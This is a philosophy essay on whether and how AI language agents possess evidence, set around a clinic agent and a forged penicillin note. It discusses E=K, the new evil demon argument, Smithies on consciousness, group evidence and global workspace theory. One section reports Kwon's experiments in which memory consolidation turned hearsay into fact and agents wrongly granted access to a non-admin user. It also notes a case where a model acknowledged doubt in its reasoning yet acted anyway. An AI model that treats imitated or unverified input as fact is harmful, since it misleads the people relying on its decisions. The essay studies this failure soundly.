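E=K, the thesis that one's evidence is all and only what one knows, easily explains why a guess isn't evidence, since a guess isn't knowledge. A retrieved note counts as evidence if the agent comes to know what the note reports. This normally requires the report to be true, its source to be reliable, and the agent to believe it. Critics object that a deceived duplicate of someone with knowledge seems equally justified.

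Clayton Littlejohn also requires knowledge. *Possessing Reasons* (Silva 2020) discusses a case he uses, in which Agnes is connected to a machine that feeds her illusions. She seems to see her brother walking across the stage at his graduation, and by coincidence he is doing so. She smiles, but the reason for her happiness can't be that he is graduating, because the machine has cut her off from that fact. Her belief is true and, from her point of view, reasonable. An agent that reads a forged note about Lin would be in a similar position if the forger knew nothing about her and happened to write the truth.

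Knowledge may be too strict a requirement, because people can overlook facts that are in plain view. Silva imagines a dinner guest who looks at a carpet of coloured squares while absorbed in conversation and forms no beliefs about how many squares of each colour there are. Still, the guest seems unjustified in not believing that blue is the most common colour, and only facts about the squares could explain why. Errol Lord therefore requires only that a person be in a position to know. The person must meet every other condition for knowledge, but need not believe the fact or believe it for the right reasons.

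The agent can therefore have an idle note in its context window as evidence. It need not yet believe the note's content, but it must be capable of believing it. A note still in the external store is harder to count as evidence. According to Silva, Lord's explanation of being in a position to know requires that the person already have relevant beliefs or experiences to attend to. A stored note would qualify only if it were already one of the agent's beliefs.

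Lord (2013) adds that to have a fact as a reason, a person must be disposed to treat it as one. Suppose Lois knows that her fish contains salmonella but reasonably believes that salmonella is harmless. She doesn't have this fact as a reason to avoid the fish, although it is an excellent one. Similarly, an agent might know that Lin took amoxicillin safely but not know that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin. It would then not have Lin's safe use of amoxicillin as a reason to choose penicillin. Lord requires only a disposition, so the agent need not treat the fact as a reason every time. An agent that normally relies on nurses' notes but overlooks one on page 200 of a long input could still have that note as evidence.

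Silva thinks that having evidence doesn't even require being in a position to know it. He replaces knowledge with awareness, which he defines as a true representation that isn't true by accident. Knowledge is one kind of awareness, but a person can also be aware of something through perception or memory without believing it. This account suits language agents better than the others if they represent the world but have no beliefs. The agent would have Lin's tolerance as evidence if a reliable process, starting from what happened to Lin, led its model to represent her tolerance as a fact.

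In one of Silva's arguments, a hooligan called Bad Henry wants to destroy a barn with a bazooka. He stops in an area full of fake barns but happens to aim at a real one. Many epistemologists say he doesn't know that it's a barn, because he could easily have stopped at a fake. Yet he justifiably believes that he is about to destroy a barn, and his reason seems to be that he is looking at one. If so, he has a fact as a reason without being in a position to know it.

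A similar situation might arise if a faulty program put most patients' notes in the wrong files but left Lin's in the right one. Whether the agent is aware of her tolerance then depends on what makes a representation non-accidental. If the agent must be unlikely to have gone wrong, it isn't aware. For Henry, Silva prefers to say that it's enough to succeed through a reliable ability, such as recognising barns by sight. But trusting a patient's file hardly seems a reliable ability in a clinic where most files contain the wrong notes. Henry also looks at the barn itself, while the agent depends entirely on the filing. His case therefore only weakly supports counting Lin's note as evidence.

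Silva's other argument uses a case in which he knows that North Rhine-Westphalia is a German state and that Germany has at most 85 million residents, and has just seen that these facts imply the same limit for the state. Before he can form the new belief, psychologists tell him a convincing lie that makes him give up the premises. He was never in a position to know the conclusion, because the psychologists would always have intervened first. Silva says he still briefly had the conclusion as a reason to start changing his beliefs.

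These cases create a dilemma for Lord's later account (2018). Lord holds that a person has a fact as a reason for a response if and only if she is in a position to manifest knowledge of how to use the fact for that response. He also holds that anyone in such a position is in a position to know the fact. These two claims can't both be true if Henry has the fact that the object is a barn as a reason but isn't in a position to know that fact. Lord could answer that Henry's reason is only that the object looks like a barn. Silva rejects this answer because Henry doesn't reason from how the object looks. But people often can't say exactly what their reasons are.

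### What retrieval supplies

A retrieved note about Lin could give the agent at least three different propositions as evidence:

- *p*: Lin took penicillin without a reaction.
- This document says that *p*.
- Text saying that *p* is in my input.

The third can be true even when the other two are false. For example, a web page might contain text that imitates an entry from Lin's record, and a search might bring that text into the context window even though her record has no such entry.

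The propositions also differ in strength. Suppose that, before the search, the probability of *p* is 0.9. If *p* is true, there is a 0.5 chance that her record contains a note saying so, and if *p* is false, there is a 0.02 chance. Learning that the note exists raises the probability of *p* to

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.02\times 0.1}\approx 0.996$$

If the agent has learned only that such text is in its input, it must also allow for imitations. If the chance of finding the text is still 0.5 when *p* is true, and 0.05 when *p* is false, the probability of *p* given the text is about 0.989. If the agent has *p* itself as evidence, the probability of *p* on that evidence is 1. On these invented numbers, the chance that the agent is wrong about Lin is therefore zero if its evidence is the first proposition, about 0.4% if it is the second and about 1.1% if it is the third.

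Schroeder's criticism of some views about perception also applies to the similar view that agents only ever have the third proposition as evidence. That view might seem safest because a forger can't make the proposition false. But if your only evidence is that something looks green to you, it takes a substantial further step to conclude that it *is* green. Most people also don't form beliefs about their own experiences before forming beliefs about what they see. Likewise, an agent may use text to choose a drug without ever representing the fact that the text is in its input.

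A better way to decide is to look at how the agent got the information. When it retrieves a note it wrote after watching a reliable test, retrieval can work like memory and bring back *p* itself. When it reads a stranger's web page, it first learns that *p* is written there, and it needs some reason to trust the page. A nurse's note falls between these cases because clinics normally rely on such notes without checking each one.

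The table applies the accounts to *p* in three versions of the case. In one, the nurse's note is accurate. In another, it is an honest mistake. In the third, a forger who knows nothing about Lin happens to write the truth. In each version the agent has retrieved the note, takes it to be true, treats it as a reason and has no cause for suspicion.

| Account of having evidence | Does the agent need beliefs? | Accurate note | Honest mistake | Lucky forgery |
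|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability condition alone | It must have them or be able to form them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptability condition with the factoring account | The same | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lower bar, for states that present *p* as true | Not if it has something like perceptual experience | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the agent would lose its support if it learned of the forgery |
| E=K and Littlejohn's requirement | Yes | Yes | No | No |
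| Being in a position to know | It must be able to form them | Yes | No | No |
| Awareness | No, but it must represent *p* as true | Yes | No | No |

When an account denies that the agent has *p*, the agent may still have a weaker proposition. After the nurse's honest mistake, it can know that the nurse reported no reaction. After the forgery, it can know only that "no reaction" appears in a document under the nurse's name. If the text came from an imitation on a web page, the agent may know only that the text is in its input. So even on E=K, an agent with a false note can still have evidence, as long as it keeps track of where the text came from.

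### Forgotten sources

People often forget where their information came from. In Alvin Goldman's best-known example, Sally read in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for health. She still believes it but has forgotten where she read it, and she has come across no other evidence for or against it. Goldman says her belief is still justified. In a second version, she read the claim in the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid, and has likewise forgotten the source. Her belief then seems unjustified, although her present state of mind could be the same as in the first version.

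The two versions are awkward for the view that justification depends only on the evidence a person has now. Sally's general trust in her memory doesn't distinguish them, because she trusts her memory equally in both. An internalist can reasonably answer that both beliefs are now justified and that the second Sally was at fault only when she first believed the tabloid. But this means that forgetting a bad source can improve a person's justification.

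On E=K, if the first Sally knows that broccoli is healthy, that fact is part of her evidence, even though the article is gone. The second Sally doesn't know it, so she doesn't have it as evidence. However, Schroeder points out that E=K doesn't settle what the first Sally's belief is *based* on. Her belief counts as supported because what she believes is part of the evidence for it, which does little to explain why she should believe it.

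Schroeder's explanation of the truism also has trouble with the second Sally. It requires her to have a conclusive reason against her belief. The tabloid's reputation could have been that reason when she first read the tabloid, but now that she has forgotten the tabloid, it is unclear what reason she still has that could defeat the belief.

The opening example of the agent's guess has the same structure. If the note records "guess: Lin tolerates penicillin", the agent has a defeater whenever it reads the note. Without the word "guess", the note looks exactly like one the agent would write after a reliable test.

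### How compression turns hearsay into fact

Some memory products routinely rewrite notes in this way, using a language model to turn conversations into short statements of fact. This step is called consolidation. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two such products, mem0 and LangMem, along with a store that kept each remark word for word. The agents tested had to grant, deny or escalate requests from Alice, a fictional employee whose real clearance was only "viewer".

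In one test, a user casually remarked that Alice had become an admin. Across five wordings of the remark, both products always recorded it as a flat statement that she was an admin, while the word-for-word store always kept the original. When given the mem0 record, all five language models wrongly granted 72% of the requests. When given the original remark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted none, but the other four models still wrongly granted 72%. The original wording therefore contained a useful warning, but it lowered the error rate of only one model.

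Kwon then labeled the memory as unverified. The average rate of wrong grants was 38% with mem0, 37% with LangMem and 17% with the word-for-word store. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrong grants, but also made agents escalate every request when the memory was correct.

The same problem arose when nobody had said anything false. In one set of conversations, Alice was an admin at first but later lost that clearance. When the same conversation included the change, both products updated the record, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened elsewhere, both products kept the old claim with no sign that it might be out of date. The agent then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 with LangMem. On E=K, an agent in this situation could lose evidence without any change to its store. It might know on Monday that Alice is an admin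 and no longer know it on Tuesday, because it is no longer true.

To find out what the agents were responding to, Kwon also put differently worded claims directly into the prompt. When the prompt flatly stated that Alice was an admin, every model made wrong grants 81% of the time. The rate was the same when the claim was falsely attributed to a "system of record". Attributing the claim to a user made little or no difference for four models but lowered the rate to 47% for the fifth, Claude Haiku 4.5. When the prompt said Alice was "probably" an admin, the two Claude models made no wrong grants, while the others made them 24% to 40% of the time. With "reportedly", four of the five models made wrong grants as often as they did with the flat statement.

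These agents mostly acted as though they had been given *p*, even when they had been given only the proposition that somebody had said *p*. They may still have registered the difference. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 granted requests because Alice was "reportedly" an admin, it mentioned the uncertainty in its written reasoning in 18 of 19 cases. The two other models whose reasoning Kwon examined never mentioned it. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what a model processes, but Sonnet seems to have had evidence that its source was weak and acted anyway.

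The results come from a single independent researcher who used small sets of invented scenarios. The rates are accurate for those scenarios but don't estimate how often such mistakes happen in practice. Several of the models were also small or old by mid-2026. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, made wrong grants only 5% of the time when the claim was hearsay, so this weakness may shrink as models improve, although even a better model can't recover a hedge that the memory store has deleted.

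One remedy is to change what the store records. When Kwon told the model that wrote the memories to preserve hedges and attributions, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%. The agent still acted on claims that users had made confidently and with authority. Another remedy is to give the agent a second source. Three models with access to a directory that listed Alice's true clearance made no wrong grants and still approved legitimate requests. The directory was always right, so the test doesn't show what happens when both sources are wrong.

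### Stores that keep their sources

Losing a source also makes mistakes harder to correct. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, gives the example of an order for 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. The correct total is $46, but someone says that the pens come to $27, and the model concludes that the total is $55. A later message points out that the figure for the pens is wrong but doesn't give the right one. The model can then work out the total again if its memory contains the quantities and prices, but not if it contains only "the total is $55". Adding filler to the shorter memory until it was as long as the other didn't help.

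The correction is an undercutting defeater because it undermines the support for $55 without showing what the total is. An agent cannot respond properly to such a defeater if it no longer knows what its conclusion depended on. Sally would have the same difficulty if she heard that the newspaper had withdrawn last year's article on broccoli.

Once the source was gone, four of the eight models Kwon tested confidently repeated the wrong total, and the other four declined to answer. But when the output format required a value, those four gave the inherited wrong total 72% to 100% of the time. They never gave it when their memory was empty, so extra information can leave an agent worse off.

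*Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes a memory system designed to avoid this loss. The system first saves each message and never rewrites the saved version. A language model then proposes facts from the message, and the program checks that their words, dates, names, negation and expressions of uncertainty match the original. It stores the facts that pass with links to their sources. In one audit, the checks rejected 11 of 132 proposed facts, most often because the facts overlapped too little with the source or contained invented values.

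The system answered 1,389 of 1,540 questions correctly (90.2%) on a test of memory for long conversations, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 both writing the memories and answering. This suggests that a system can keep its sources and still have good recall. But the figures come from the developer, who ran no controlled comparison with a version that discarded its sources. The test also didn't measure whether agents became more cautious about hearsay.

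For Lin, such a system could save "Lin tolerates penicillin" with a link to the nurse's original message. By default, it retrieves the short fact for speed and leaves the original for later inspection, so the context window might contain *p* without the nurse's words. On the narrow view, the agent wouldn't have those words as evidence while choosing a drug, but on the moderate view it could if it was able to follow the link. If only a doctor can follow the link, the doctor might have evidence that the agent lacks.

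Joshi also stresses that a link to a source doesn't establish that the source is true. The link may lead to a message that the nurse based on the wrong file or that someone forged. An agent that follows the link can still fall back from "Lin tolerates penicillin" to "this message says that Lin tolerates penicillin". If the clinic later discovers that the nurse mixed up two patients on Tuesday, the agent can find every conclusion that depended on what she wrote that day.

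## Whether having evidence requires consciousness

Suppose again that the agents at two clinics have identical weights, memory stores and context windows, including a note that a patient called Lin took penicillin without a reaction. Both agents recommend penicillin. In the northern clinic, a nurse wrote the note and it is true, but in the southern clinic, someone forged it to hide a severe reaction.

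On E=K, only the northern agent could have Lin's tolerance as evidence. But the southern agent doesn't seem to have reasoned any worse, since it did the same thing with the same text. Internalists about evidence use a more extreme case of this kind in the new evil demon argument, which is probably their best argument.

### The deceived duplicate

Stewart Cohen published the argument in 1984 as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In his example, a woman has experiences, apparent memories and beliefs exactly like yours, but a powerful demon causes all of them and almost nothing around her is as it seems. Her beliefs come from an unreliable process, so reliabilism implies that they are unjustified. Yet she seems just as reasonable as you are. Cohen's explanation is that the demon deceives her by giving her the same reasons that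 you have.

Littlejohn, in *Reasons and Theoretical Rationality*, sets out how evidentialists get from this intuition to a claim about evidence. Slightly simplified, the reasoning is:

1. Two subjects who share all their non-factive mental states are equally rational in what they believe.
2. What it is rational to believe depends entirely on one's evidence.
3. The best explanation is that two such subjects have the same evidence.

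The argument needs only a deception that leaves no trace inside the subject, so it doesn't matter that the forger deceives the southern agent about one note while the demon deceives his victim about nearly everything.

The last step does not follow deductively, since different evidence can support the same conclusion. A defender of E=K can say that the southern agent has only the weaker evidence that such a note is in its input, and that this also makes penicillin a sensible choice. But this evidence supports penicillin less strongly. Using the earlier figures, the probability that Lin tolerates penicillin is 0.989 given the southern agent's evidence and 1 given the northern agent's. If the clinics require a test whenever the risk of a reaction is above 0.5%, the northern agent may recommend penicillin at once, but the southern agent ought to order a test. Nothing inside the southern agent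 could have led it to order one, because the two systems are identical.

A defender of E=K can accept this result and say that agents sometimes can't tell what their evidence is. On this view, the southern agent made a mistake but has a perfect excuse. Internalists find this unsatisfying because the agent seems to have done well, and excuses are for those who did badly. The intuition favours internalism here, but it is about rationality, so it supports a conclusion about evidence only when combined with the second step.

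Some internalists add that evidence consists of mental states. Littlejohn discusses an argument for this view that starts from cases where an agent is mistaken. The southern agent's reason can't be that Lin took penicillin safely, because she didn't. So its reason must be an inner state that represents her as having done so. If both agents have the same reason, the northern agent's reason is an inner state too. Littlejohn points out three ways to resist this argument. The shared reason might be a proposition, which is false in the southern agent's case. The agents might have different reasons. Or the southern agent might have no reason, even though something explains its choice. Littlejohn prefers to treat reasons as facts, which fits how people normally talk. A doctor who asked the northern agent why it chose penicillin would expect to hear about Lin's history, not about the agent's internal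 states.

### Inner states and conscious states

The intuition about the demon's victim comes easily because we can imagine being her. Littlejohn says that whether a decision is rational depends largely on how things look from the decision-maker's perspective. If language agents have no experiences, nothing looks any way to them, so an internalist may doubt that the southern agent has a perspective from which its decisions could be rational.

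The doubt is reasonable only if evidence depends on *conscious* inner states. An internalist could instead say that it depends on inner states of any kind, including unconscious representations. The demon case doesn't favor either view, because the victim shares both your conscious experiences and your unconscious representations. Byrne similarly points out in *Smithies's Mentalism and E=K* that a follower of Williamson who thinks knowing is a mental state can accept that justification depends only on mental states (mentalism) without giving consciousness any special role.

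In *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019), Declan Smithies defends phenomenal accessibilism, a form of evidentialism on which evidence depends on phenomenal consciousness. Phenomenally conscious states, such as seeing red or feeling pain, are states that there is something it is like to be in. The theory also requires that people have access to facts about what their evidence justifies.

Michael Huemer's phenomenal conservatism, a simpler view in the same tradition, holds that if it seems to you that *p* and you have no defeaters, you thereby have at least some justification for believing that *p*. Philosophers usually take seemings to be conscious, so a system without experiences couldn't get justification in this way. It would have no justification at all only if all justification ultimately came from seemings, which is a stronger claim than Huemer's principle.

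### The argument from blindsight

Smithies (2019) argues in *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight* that having evidence requires consciousness, using patients who have information about a shape without consciously seeing it. These patients have damage to the primary visual cortex, which leaves a large blind area in their field of vision. Many of them experience nothing when a researcher shows them an X or an O there, but if the researcher makes them guess which it was, they are often right, because another part of the brain still represents the shape.

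These patients can learn that their guesses are reliable and infer what is in front of them. Smithies asks whether the unconscious information justifies a belief without any such inference. He argues that it doesn't:

1. Until they learn that they are reliable, patients tend not to form beliefs about what is in the blind area.
2. This is entirely rational, since they have a problem with vision and not with reasoning.
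3. If the unconscious information were evidence that justified a belief, it would be less than fully rational to withhold that belief.
4. So the unconscious information is not evidence of that kind.

In the discussion after the post, Eric Thomson suggests that the patients are justified but don't know it. Smithies replies that they would then be like a juror who refuses to accept conclusive evidence that the defendant is innocent. That comparison seems unfair to people who are reasoning well.

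But an externalist can agree that actual blindsight patients lack this evidence without appealing to consciousness. The information in a patient's brain doesn't prompt beliefs or enter freely into his reasoning, so he may not possess it. Smithies therefore imagines a patient with super-blindsight, who spontaneously forms beliefs about the blind area from unconscious information. Smithies thinks that, without inference, the only rational response for this patient is still to withhold belief.

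Miyazono notes in *Actual Blindsighters and Stipulated Blindsighters* that the argument is crucial to the first half of Smithies's book. Much therefore depends on how well it applies to the imaginary patient, the super-blindsighter, and it is weaker in his case. Actual patients withhold belief, and their good sense in other matters is evidence that this is rational. The super-blindsighter doesn't withhold belief, so his behaviour provides no similar evidence. We have to rely on our judgment about an unusual case, in which a man finds himself believing that there is an X beside him and has no idea why.

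Smithies also argues more generally that experience justifies beliefs about both the world and itself. When it visually seems to you that there is an X, the experience justifies believing that there is an X and that you are having such an experience. By reflection, you can then conclude that you have justification for believing that there is an X. Unconscious information does not justify beliefs about itself. If it could still justify beliefs about the world, a patient might be justified in believing "there is an X, and I have no justification for believing so". Smithies thinks that nobody could be justified in believing this.

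### Zombies and their substitutes for belief

Smithies (2019), in *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, asks what you would lose if you woke up tomorrow as a philosophical zombie, a creature that looks and acts as you do but has no conscious experience. Smithies assumes only that we can conceive of such a change, and takes no position on whether it could happen.

On one view of the mind, if you became a zombie, a being that functions as you do but has no consciousness, you would lose your experiences but keep the rest of your mental life, because we have one concept of mind as experience and another of mind as the cause of behaviour. Smithies thinks you would lose more. He allows that zombies represent the world, since psychology often explains behaviour by unconscious representations. But he argues that they have no justification for believing anything, and therefore no knowledge. He concludes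 that they have no beliefs or perceptions either, because beliefs and perceptions are states that justify further beliefs.

Smithies says that zombies have "z-liefs", which cause behaviour much as beliefs do but can't give a zombie reasons to believe or act. This is his reply to the objection that his view leaves belief with no role to play.

If Smithies is right and the clinic agents are unconscious, neither has any evidence about Lin, even after the northern agent finds the nurse's note. Each has only something that plays a similar causal role, which we could call z-evidence. A doctor would still have good reason to prefer an agent that handles its z-evidence well. If one agent recommended penicillin after reading two reliable reports of severe reactions, she would reject its advice and the developer would try to fix it. They could judge the agent by the same rules of probability that they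 would apply to a nurse. On Smithies's view, though, the agent would have worked badly without ignoring any reason, because it had none.

The step from justification to belief is open to question. People hold beliefs that don't justify anything, such as guesses they have talked themselves into. Smithies must therefore mean that beliefs are the *kind* of state that can justify other beliefs, even though particular ones fail to. A functionalist can reply that z-liefs cause action, combine in inference and change in response to new information, which is enough to make them beliefs. Someone could also accept Smithies's theory of justification and conclude that zombies have beliefs that are never justified, so the conclusion about evidence doesn't depend on the conclusion about belief.

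### A functional substitute for awareness

The super-blindsighter seems irrational partly because he knows of no source for his belief. But an agent that relies on a retrieved note may be able to quote the note, identify the nurse who wrote it, check how often her notes have been wrong, and withdraw its advice if the note turns out to be forged. None of these abilities obviously requires conscious experience.

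Philosophers call something close to this "access consciousness". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini define a state as access conscious to the extent that it is available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. Actual patients with blindsight have only limited access to what their brains represent, so we can't tell from their case whether they lack evidence because they lack experience or because they lack access.

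Jessie Munton raises a similar worry in the discussion of Smithies's post. She suggests that a super-blindsighter might learn to recognise a faint feeling that accompanies his accurate beliefs. The feeling would have none of the richness of sight, but it could indicate that he was using a reliable ability. Munton worries that once we spell out the role consciousness is meant to play, something quite unlike ordinary experience might fill it. Smithies answers that justification can begin with experience but not with a feeling of confidence, because that feeling itself needs justification. A person can be unjustified in feeling certain, but not in having a visual experience.

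This answer doesn't clearly apply to an agent that registers the text in its input. The agent's confidence that Lin tolerates penicillin may need justification, but it doesn't register the words of the note for a reason, any more than people see colours for reasons. Registering the text could also support both a conclusion about Lin and the conclusion that the input contains a note about Lin, which are the two roles Smithies gives to experience. The agent would then not have to assert that Lin tolerates penicillin while admitting that it has no grounds for thinking so. This depends on whether the agent accurately reports what it relied on, which researchers have to test.

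Smithies would deny that the substitute justifies anything, because he holds that functional differences make no epistemic difference unless they bring experience with them. But the argument from two jobs no longer supports him here, since it shows at most that a system must have access to its evidence. He also needs the premise that only conscious states can provide that access. Functionalists will reject this premise, though people who find it obvious that an unfeeling system has no reasons will accept it.

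### Dreamless sleep

Sleeping people are a problem for any view that makes all evidence depend on current experience, as in the case of the bird watcher napping at camp. Moon, in *Evidentialism, Time-Slice Mentalism, and Dreamless Asleep*, turns the problem into an argument that four popular claims can't all be true:

- A justified belief is based on the believer's evidence.
- What a person is justified in believing at a time depends only on her mental properties at that time.
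- All evidence either is experiential or counts as evidence because of other evidence that is.
- People have justified beliefs during dreamless sleep.

Moon gives the example of Tim, a student who considers the law of non-contradiction for the first time, finds it clearly true and falls asleep. At 2:00 he is sleeping dreamlessly. If his belief is justified, he has evidence for it, and that evidence must be in his mind at 2:00. The evidence must also either involve an experience he is having at 2:00 or depend on other evidence that does, but Tim is having no experiences at that time.

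One could deny that Tim's belief is justified while he sleeps. Moon replies that we don't treat claims about what sleepers know as loose talk. If someone says a door sensor knows we walked past, and we ask whether it *really* knows, they will probably take it back. But if we ask whether a sleeping man really knows his own name, people will say yes. The clinic agent is a less clear case. Some people would take back the claim that it knows about Lin as quickly as they would for the door sensor, and others would defend it.

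The remaining responses have different consequences for unconscious agents. If Tim's evidence includes a disposition to have an experience when he wakes, or the experience he had before he slept, then he has evidence only because he is a conscious being who is asleep. This would not give evidence to an agent that never has experiences. Such an agent could have evidence if some evidence is not experiential at all. And if a belief can be justified without evidence, the agent might be justified in its conclusions about Lin even if Smithies is right that it has no evidence. McCain (2015), in *No Knowledge without Evidence*, rejects this last option, arguing that an earlier version of Moon's example is not a case of knowledge without evidence.

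The example of a sleeping person gives good reason to deny that having evidence requires current experience. But the sleeper has been awake before and will be again, so the example doesn't show that a language agent that has never had any experiences could have evidence.

### Evidence in an organisation's files

Organisations are a better comparison, because few people think that a government or a hospital has experiences of its own. Brown (2021), in *Group Evidence*, points out that we often say, for example, that a government knew a new strain of Covid was especially transmissible. Many philosophers take such statements literally. If a group has beliefs, whether they are justified depends partly on its evidence, so we need an account of what that evidence is.

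If a nurse notices a rash on her way out of the hospital and tells nobody, it is odd to say that the hospital already has evidence of an allergy. The simplest account of group evidence, on which a group has whatever evidence any of its members has, therefore attributes too much evidence to the hospital. Brown argues for an "inflationary" account, on which a group's evidence is not a simple function of its members' evidence. She also gives an account of group evidence in her book *Groups as epistemic and moral agents* (2024).

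Suppose three nurses on different wards each record one bad reaction to the same batch of penicillin. The hospital's computer adds up the reports and blocks further orders from that batch. Nobody has read all three reports, so nobody on the staff has evidence of a pattern. Still, it seems natural to say that the hospital has evidence that the batch is faulty and acts on it.

*Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* defends a view that fits this case. On this view, a group can know something that none of its members knows, if it has a structure that works properly for the group's purposes. The structure may include devices that store or process information. The paper also responds to objections from Jennifer Lackey.

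*When Do Groups Know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a stricter, widely accepted account on which a group possesses a reason only if its members jointly accept it, or would jointly accept it, as the group's reason. The three reports might pass this test, since the staff would accept them if they saw them, but a file that everyone would dismiss as unreliable would fail it. Someone who holds this view can say that the hospital has evidence only because conscious people run it.

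*Belief beyond groups* (2023) argues that groups can't have beliefs, because a belief is part of a system of rational relations that a mind integrates in consciousness. On that view, talk of what a hospital believes can be useful, but it isn't literally true. The same argument would imply that language agents have no beliefs if they aren't conscious.

The hospital example makes it more plausible that evidence can be in files that nobody is thinking about, but it doesn't show that an unconscious agent can have evidence by itself. People wrote the reports, set up the computer and could read the results, so the hospital's evidence may depend on their consciousness even though the hospital has none. The clinic agent might then be one of the devices through which the clinic has evidence about Lin. This would explain why it sounds right to say that the evidence was available and the system missed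 it, without settling whether the agent itself had any. The explanation works less well for an agent that its developer leaves to run alone for months, collecting web pages that no person sees.

### Cappelen and Dever on what models have as evidence

Cappelen and Dever argue that language models have evidence of their own. They are answering a sceptic who says that models are cut off from the world, have no senses to gain evidence with, and so can't be justified in believing or knowing anything. They first point out that ChatGPT can give good reasons for what it says. When they ask whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk, it describes the band's sound and lyrics and lists later groups the band inspired.

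They realise that the answers might only appear justified, so they look for the evidence behind them. Sometimes it is easy to find. If you tell ChatGPT the colour of your car and later ask what colour it is, its evidence seems to be your testimony. The same would apply to a nurse's note in the clinic agent's context window.

It is harder to say what evidence ChatGPT has that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. Cappelen and Dever reject the suggestion that its training text told it so, because a model doesn't understand English when training begins and so can't be told anything in English. Models also know things that weren't in the training text and reject things that were.

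They suggest instead that the model's evidence is its inclination to continue text in a certain way, which they compare to our sense of grammar. A fluent speaker can hear that one bizarre sentence is grammatical and that another string of words isn't, usually without being able to explain why. We treat this sense as evidence, and it comes from long exposure to a language and a brain that evolution prepared for it. A model's inclinations also come from long exposure to language. They say that having such an inclination may be the model's way of looking to see what the capital of Mongolia is. They admit that the differences between the two kinds of training might matter, and that the model might have evidence only in an extended sense.

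Their account of testimony is more convincing, but it needs some qualification, because a system could repeat the colour of your car by copying your words. A system that trusted reliable speakers more than unreliable ones would provide better support, but in Kwon's tests several models treated "reportedly" much like a flat assertion. However, people also often fail to discount hearsay, and we still accept that they receive testimony.

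The account of inclinations has a more serious problem. If ChatGPT's inclination to say something is both the source of its belief and its evidence, then it has evidence for every belief it forms this way, including its belief in a book that doesn't exist. The account's defenders could answer that the evidence is sometimes very weak, but then its strength must depend on something besides the inclination, and the obvious candidate is reliability.

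Suppose a model is inclined to assert 98% of true claims about capital cities and 1% of false ones, but 60% of true claims about rare drugs and 40% of false ones. If a claim starts with a probability of 0.5, learning that the model is inclined to assert it changes the probability to

$$\frac{0.98\times 0.5}{0.98\times 0.5+0.01\times 0.5}\approx 0.99\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{0.6\times 0.5}{0.6\times 0.5+0.4\times 0.5}=0.6$$

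for capitals and drugs respectively. For someone who knows these rates, the inclination is excellent evidence about capitals and poor evidence about drugs.

The comparison with grammar obscures this need for reliability. What fluent speakers find acceptable helps make a sentence grammatical in their language, so their judgments about grammar can't often be wrong. A model's inclination to say that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia doesn't help make it the capital. Cappelen and Dever's comparison with vision is better here, since eyesight can also be wrong about the world, but it brings back the problem of blindsight. A model that produces "Ulaanbaatar" with no idea where the answer came from is very like a blindsight patient who guesses "X". Smithies allows that such a patient can infer that he is probably right once he knows that he is inclined to guess "X" and that his guesses are generally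 reliable. A language agent could imitate this inference if it kept a record of how often its unaided answers had been correct. Smithies would deny that this gave an unconscious agent any justification, but the record would answer the objection that the agent has no basis for its guesses.

Inclinations also respond differently from experiences to contrary evidence. A stick in water still looks bent even if you know it is straight. But when the agent follows its note about the Mill Street pharmacy, it is no longer inclined to give the Sunday hours it would give from its weights alone. On Cappelen and Dever's view, the evidence for Sunday opening seems to have disappeared, though we would expect the note only to outweigh it. They could say that the model is still disposed to answer "open" whenever the note is absent, and that this disposition is the evidence. But the agent would then have evidence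 in its weights that plays no part in its current reasoning, which only a wide or moderate view of possession allows.

### Whether language agents are unconscious

If having evidence requires consciousness, language agents are excluded only if they have no experiences, and philosophers also disagree about whether they do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if global workspace theory is right, language agents might easily be made conscious, if they aren't already.

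According to global workspace theory, one of the leading scientific theories of consciousness, the mind contains many specialised modules, for example for vision, memory and movement, which work in parallel. The modules share a workspace that can hold only a little information at a time. Information from the modules competes to enter the workspace, which processes what gets in and sends it back to the modules for use in planning, speech and action. A representation is conscious when it is in the workspace. The theory explains, for instance, why a person who sees a different image with each eye experiences the images alternately rather than both at once.

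Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat consciousness as a kind of information processing. Their argument requires only that systems with a workspace are conscious given the actual laws of nature, not in every possible world, so they can leave open whether zombies are possible. They conclude that existing language agents come close to having the right kind of workspace, and that simple design changes would complete it.

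In an agent with such a workspace, Lin's note would compete with other retrieved text for a limited number of places. If it got a place, the program would pass it to the parts of the system that plan, write and store memories, and on this theory the agent would be conscious of it. The agent wouldn't be conscious of retrieved text that didn't get a place. Being conscious of the note wouldn't necessarily be enough for Smithies, who thinks that perceptual experience justifies beliefs only because it has the right phenomenal character, a kind of "presentational force". He denies that feeling inclined to believe something plays the same role. So an agent might have experiences, but not the kind that can justify a belief about Lin.

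Babic and Wilson (2026), in *The Problem of Other AI Minds*, doubt that anyone can establish whether current AI systems, or their near descendants, are conscious. They argue that the usual answers to how we know other people have minds don't carry over to AI. We can reason by analogy that other people are conscious, since they have bodies like ours and behave as we do when we have feelings. AI systems have no comparable bodies, and although they produce similar language, developers designed them to imitate ours. Babic and Wilson compare this to learning that a hidden puppeteer controls someone's behaviour, after which the behaviour no longer supports the analogy.

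Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on a theory of consciousness rather than on a resemblance to people, but Babic and Wilson argue that neither approach is likely to settle whether AI systems are conscious. One difficulty is that the evidence for global workspace theory comes largely from humans, who can report what they experience. This evidence may show which human brain processes accompany consciousness without showing that the same organisation in software would be enough to produce it. Babic and Wilson are equally doubtful that anyone can prove AI systems are not conscious, because a system that fails a test based on human or animal consciousness might still have experiences.

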